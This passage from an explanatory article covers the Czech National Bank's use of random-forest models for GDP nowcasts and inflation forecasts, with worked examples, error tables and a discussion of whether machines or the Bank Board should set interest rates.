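| Two quarters later | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Three quarters later | 0.102 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

After four quarters, forecast inflation is 0.03 points too high. The implied interest rate is too high by 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.03, or about 0.14 points. That is a little more than half the quarter-point step the Board took in June, so it could change the result of a close vote but not much else.

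The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Error in the implied rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| Growth is also 0.2 points too high in the quarter before | 0.29 |
| The rule responds only to forecast inflation | 0.04 |
| The bank makes only a quarter of the change at first | 0.04 |
| The economists think the economy's capacity has grown by 0.2% too | 0.00 |

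The Board can often correct an error in the estimate for the previous quarter. In the summer 2026 round, for example, the first official figure for the second quarter came out before the bank published its forecast. The third quarter had barely begun, so the Board could correct an error in that estimate only in a later round.

By the same arithmetic, the 0.01-point gap between the average errors of the random forest and the economists would change the interest rate by less than 0.01 points, so the choice of estimate hardly matters for a typical decision. It would matter more in an unusual quarter, when one estimate misses by a full point more than the other.

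### The Board against the model in 2022

Disagreements about how the economy works can affect rate decisions far more than errors in the nowcast. In 2022 the Board kept the main rate at 7%, while the DSGE model implied 8% or more. That difference of at least one percentage point is at least seven times the 0.14 points in the example.

Michl gave the Board's reasons in his lecture at MIT. The members thought that most of the inflation came from imported energy and goods, which Czech interest rates can't make cheaper on world markets. They also thought the model overstated the effect of higher rates, because it didn't allow for Czech companies borrowing in euros to avoid high rates at home. Instead of raising rates further, the Board promised to keep them high for longer and argued publicly for a strong koruna, which makes imports cheaper. The model indicated that the koruna would strengthen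 only if rates kept rising, but in spring 2023, with the rate still at 7%, the koruna reached its strongest level ever against the euro.

The Board also used the Rushin index, which is built from quickly available electricity, toll and search data, to watch for inflation caused by strong demand. It concluded that demand stayed weak throughout 2023. This is probably the clearest example of an estimate of current activity influencing Czech interest rates, though the estimate did not come from a random forest.

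The later return of inflation to 2% doesn't prove that the Board was right to overrule the model. Global commodity prices fell and supply chains recovered in the same period, and nobody knows what would have happened with interest rates at 9%. Michl cites a BIS study that attributes 85% of the fluctuations in Czech inflation to global factors. If that is right, higher rates would have achieved little, but the Board also deserves less credit for the fall in inflation. He accepts that part of the problem was domestic, since Czech core inflation, which excludes the most volatile prices, was the highest in the EU from November 2021 to October 2022. A higher rate might have reduced that part sooner.

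### A forest that forecasts inflation

Michl concluded that the bank needed other models. On 30 April 2026, the day of the MIT lecture, the CNB published its working paper on forecasting inflation with a random forest, which he co-wrote with Filip Blaha, Jan Botka and Josef Švéda. He therefore both advocates these tools and heads the bank that would use them. The reviewer listed on the paper also works at the bank.

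The paper uses a quantile regression forest to forecast monthly inflation 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. Its data are 72 monthly indicators, including the Rushin index, from May 2002 to September 2025. An ordinary random forest gives one number, a weighted average of past outcomes. A quantile regression forest uses the same weights to estimate how likely different outcomes are.

| Monthly inflation (%) | Weight | Running total |
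|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A quantile is the first inflation rate in the table at which the running total reaches the chosen share. The total passes 0.5 at 0.2%, so the median forecast is 0.2%. It passes 0.1 at −0.1% and 0.9 at 0.7%, so the forest gives an 80% chance that inflation will be between those two rates. The weighted average is 0.33%, well above the median, because one of the six months had very high inflation.

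A board can use a forecast that gives the probabilities of different outcomes to weigh risks that a single number doesn't show. If inflation is most likely to be near the target but has a one-in-ten chance of being far above it, some members may prefer to keep rates a little higher as insurance.

### One number from the range

The bank still needs a central forecast, which Blaha and colleagues calculate from five quantiles. The weights on the quantiles change every month, but they must add up to 1 and stay within set limits.

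| Quantile | Value in the example (%) | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 50% (median) | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 |

The program finds the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors over 12 months. A month's influence halves every six months, so the newest counts for about 15% of the total and the oldest for 4%. If inflation has repeatedly come in above the median forecast, the program moves weight to the upper quantiles.

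In the example, weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05 give a forecast of 0.235%. After a run of high inflation, the weights could shift as far as 0, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, and the forecast would rise to 0.33%. After a run of low inflation, the forecast could fall to 0.15%. The range of outcomes is the same in all three cases.

This corrects for a weakness of forests, which tend to underestimate inflation when it rises above most of the rates in their training data. But the program can adjust only after the forecasts have started to miss, and the limits on the weights prevent large adjustments.

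### Gains over simpler models

Blaha and colleagues tested the method on the years since 2011, retraining the forest each month on a growing sample. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points of monthly inflation. The best benchmark is the most accurate of four simpler methods: a naive rule, two models based on past inflation, and an average of about 500 linear quantile regressions.

| Months ahead | Best benchmark | Forest, ordinary average | Forest, changing weights |
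|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.661 |
| 9 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.659 | 0.700 | 0.662 |

With changing weights, the forest's error was 5% to 8% lower than the best benchmark's up to nine months ahead and practically the same at 12 months. This comparison is slightly harsh on the forest, because nobody could have known in advance which benchmark would do best at each horizon. The forest's error was 5% to 13% lower than that of the main linear reference, the simpler of the two models based on past inflation.

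The ordinary forest was less accurate than the best benchmark at three of the four horizons, so most of the improvement came from the changing weights, not the forest itself. The bank could check this by applying the same weights to the linear quantile regressions, which also produce a range. When scored on the whole range, the forest was 5% better than those regressions at three months and at most 3% better at longer horizons.

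All these errors are large, since inflation of 2% a year is only about 0.17% a month. A few extreme months probably account for much of the error. Czech consumer prices jumped by 6% in January 2023, and missing by 5 percentage points in just one of about 175 monthly forecasts would make up roughly a third of the forest's total squared error at three months. The ranking of the methods may therefore depend on a handful of months.

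The forest did badly in 2021–2023, when a good forecast would have been most valuable. Annual inflation rose above the top of the forest's 90% range for six months ahead. Blaha and colleagues attribute this to training on a period of low and stable inflation, and note that the linear models did no better. They argue that the forest can now handle another surge because it has been trained on the last one. Their evidence is a test on the forest's own training data, which is much easier than forecasting a new surge.

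The paper also shows how board members could use one model to support different decisions. It finds that the risk of high inflation has been somewhat greater since mid-2024 than before the surge, and advises caution about cutting rates too quickly. But it also finds that much of this risk comes from fuel prices, which the CNB can't control, and concludes that there is less need for tighter policy.

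### "The judge remains human"

Michl's phrase from Kyoto describes the present arrangement, and EconoTimes adds that "this could change". A bank could let a machine estimate GDP without any economist adjusting the result and still leave the interest rate to the Board. The distinction matters because the arguments for machines are mostly about estimating the economy, while those for people are mostly about choosing the rate.

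The law is the most obvious obstacle to setting interest rates automatically. The Czech National Bank Act makes the Bank Board responsible for monetary policy, and the president appoints its members. If they make a bad decision, the public knows who made it, and the president can choose other people when their terms end. A program couldn't be held accountable in this way. Parliament could change the law, but even with better forecasts, somebody would still have to choose the program's goal, such as how much unemployment to accept to lower inflation faster.

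A board could also hand over the decision without changing any law, by approving whatever the model implies. In an interview that Central Banking published in December 2024, Michl warned against relying too much on forecasting models and compared the danger to "automation complacency" in cars, according to MNI, a financial news service. Drivers who trust an automatic system stop watching the road. He was defending judgement against the older type of model, but the warning applies equally to a random forest, and perhaps more so once it has a good record. He also described algorithms as assistants in the title of an April 2025 speech, *Imagine a world where algorithms and technology assist us*.

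People can also explain a decision better than a model can. During the inflation surge, Michl gave interviews to Bloomberg and the largest Czech tabloid, and he used a ketchup bottle in a video to explain shortages and how they end. These explanations were part of the policy, because workers who expect 2% inflation ask for smaller pay rises than workers who expect 10%. Shapley values can show which indicators raised a forecast, but they can't be used to explain to a family with a mortgage why a higher rate is necessary. Blaha and colleagues stress that such results are descriptive, not causal.

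Unprecedented shocks are harder to forecast for a model that learns only from past data, and AI itself may cause one. Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, examined AI's possible effects in *AI and monetary policy* (2026), a speech for a conference in Rome in July. If households expect AI to make them richer, they may spend more now and push up inflation. If they fear for their jobs, they may save more. Investment in data centres may also go mainly to the United States and China. Lane concluded that the net effect on the natural rate of interest, the rate that balances saving and investment, is uncertain, and recommended a "data-dependent approach".

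The speech was about AI's effect on the economy, not about whether AI should set interest rates, but it shows that economists without past examples can reason through several possibilities and watch for signs of each. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin, describes how AI affects demand and supply at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether strong growth is inflationary. In the example with the 0.2-point miss, that distinction determined whether the interest rate was off by 0.14 points or not at all. A more accurate GDP nowcast doesn't help with it. People can also get it wrong, and there is no earlier AI boom for them or the forest model to learn from.

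Another risk is that many central banks will make the same mistake at once. The BIS offers central bankers *BISTRO*, a single general model for economic series, and *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, calls such dependence on similar models a "model monoculture". If the forecast errors of ten central banks each have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the formula for averaging trees gives their average error a standard deviation of only 0.08 when the errors are independent, but 0.24 when they have a correlation of 0.9. In the second case, the banks would tend to set rates too high or too low together. Banks could still get different results from the same model by using their own data and judgement. The risk isn't new, since most forecasters missed the inflation surge of 2021–2023 without any shared AI.

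Given the same data, settings and random draws, a model always produces the same estimate, whoever is on the Board. In 2022 the president replaced almost all the Board's members, and policy changed with them. The model's consistency also makes its errors easier to study, because the bank can rerun it on old data, which it can't do with a committee. But a model can also be wrong repeatedly, as the random forest was about inflation during the surge.

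Speed is a real advantage in estimating GDP, but it matters less for interest-rate decisions because the Board votes only at its meetings. When a vote falls between two quarterly forecasts, as in June 2026, a random forest could give the Board a new GDP estimate that morning. Weekly estimates would add little between meetings.

The most ambitious argument is that AI is free of institutional bias. A February 2025 Czech National Bank blog post, which Michl co-wrote, argues that AI models "operate independently of any specific economic theory". He believes theory and habit misled his own bank. At MIT, he said an exaggerated fear of deflation had led it to weaken the koruna from 2013 to 2017 and to keep interest rates below inflation for too long.

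People choose a random forest's indicators and training period, even though they don't write an economic theory into it. A forest trained on years of low inflation will tend to forecast low inflation. The blog post was about language models, which learn from economists' writing and can pick up their theories too. A forecasting model also wouldn't have removed the fear of deflation, because that fear was about which outcome the bank most wanted to avoid.

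A model could help the bank resist outside pressure. In July 2026 Michl rejected calls for lower rates from the prime minister, Andrej Babiš. If the bank published an estimate from a model it couldn't adjust to suit the occasion, politicians would find it harder to accuse its economists of inventing a reason for high rates. They might instead argue about how the bank had built the model.

Lane's *AI and the euro area economy*, based on a March 2026 speech, lists stronger analysis within central banks among AI's possible benefits. A sensible division of work at the CNB would probably be similar, with the random forest model producing the routine estimate, economists required to record their reasons when they change it, and the Board voting on rates.

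### The bank's own AI systems

The CNB's use of the word "AI" has changed quickly. Lead Stories' *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI To Forecast* (2025) reported that in June 2025, after a TikTok video mocked the idea of AI inflation forecasts, a spokeswoman confirmed that the bank had announced no plan to use AI for its macroeconomic forecasts. Yet the bank had been using machine learning for GDP nowcasts since 2023. Her statement is consistent with this if "AI" then meant chatbots, but by November 2026 the governor was using the word for a random forest.

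The bank runs AI on its own servers for sensitive information and uses cloud tools for other work, with a rule on which data may leave its systems. A central bank needs such a rule because traders could profit from an unpublished forecast or a draft of the Board's decision. The Czech National Bank's *AI & Data Science* reports that a server with four Nvidia chips went into operation in February 2026 and that the bank added four more chips in October. Since the spring, all employees have been able to use an internal chat service with two language models, and their conversations and documents stay inside the bank. The GDP forest needs none of this hardware, since an ordinary laptop can grow 1,000 trees from 120 quarters of data.

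In 2025 the bank also set up a laboratory, CNB Lab, to test AI, blockchain, stablecoins and bitcoin. One part of the lab, a shared environment where analysts write and run statistical code, had already opened in December 2024. In August 2026 the Board added an AI Division to coordinate the work across the bank.

The CNB already uses AI to help with one official task, licensing crypto-asset service providers. In 2025 it received 258 applications, more than were filed in any other EU country. AI tools checked the documents for missing information and inconsistencies, and the bank's experts decided who got a licence.
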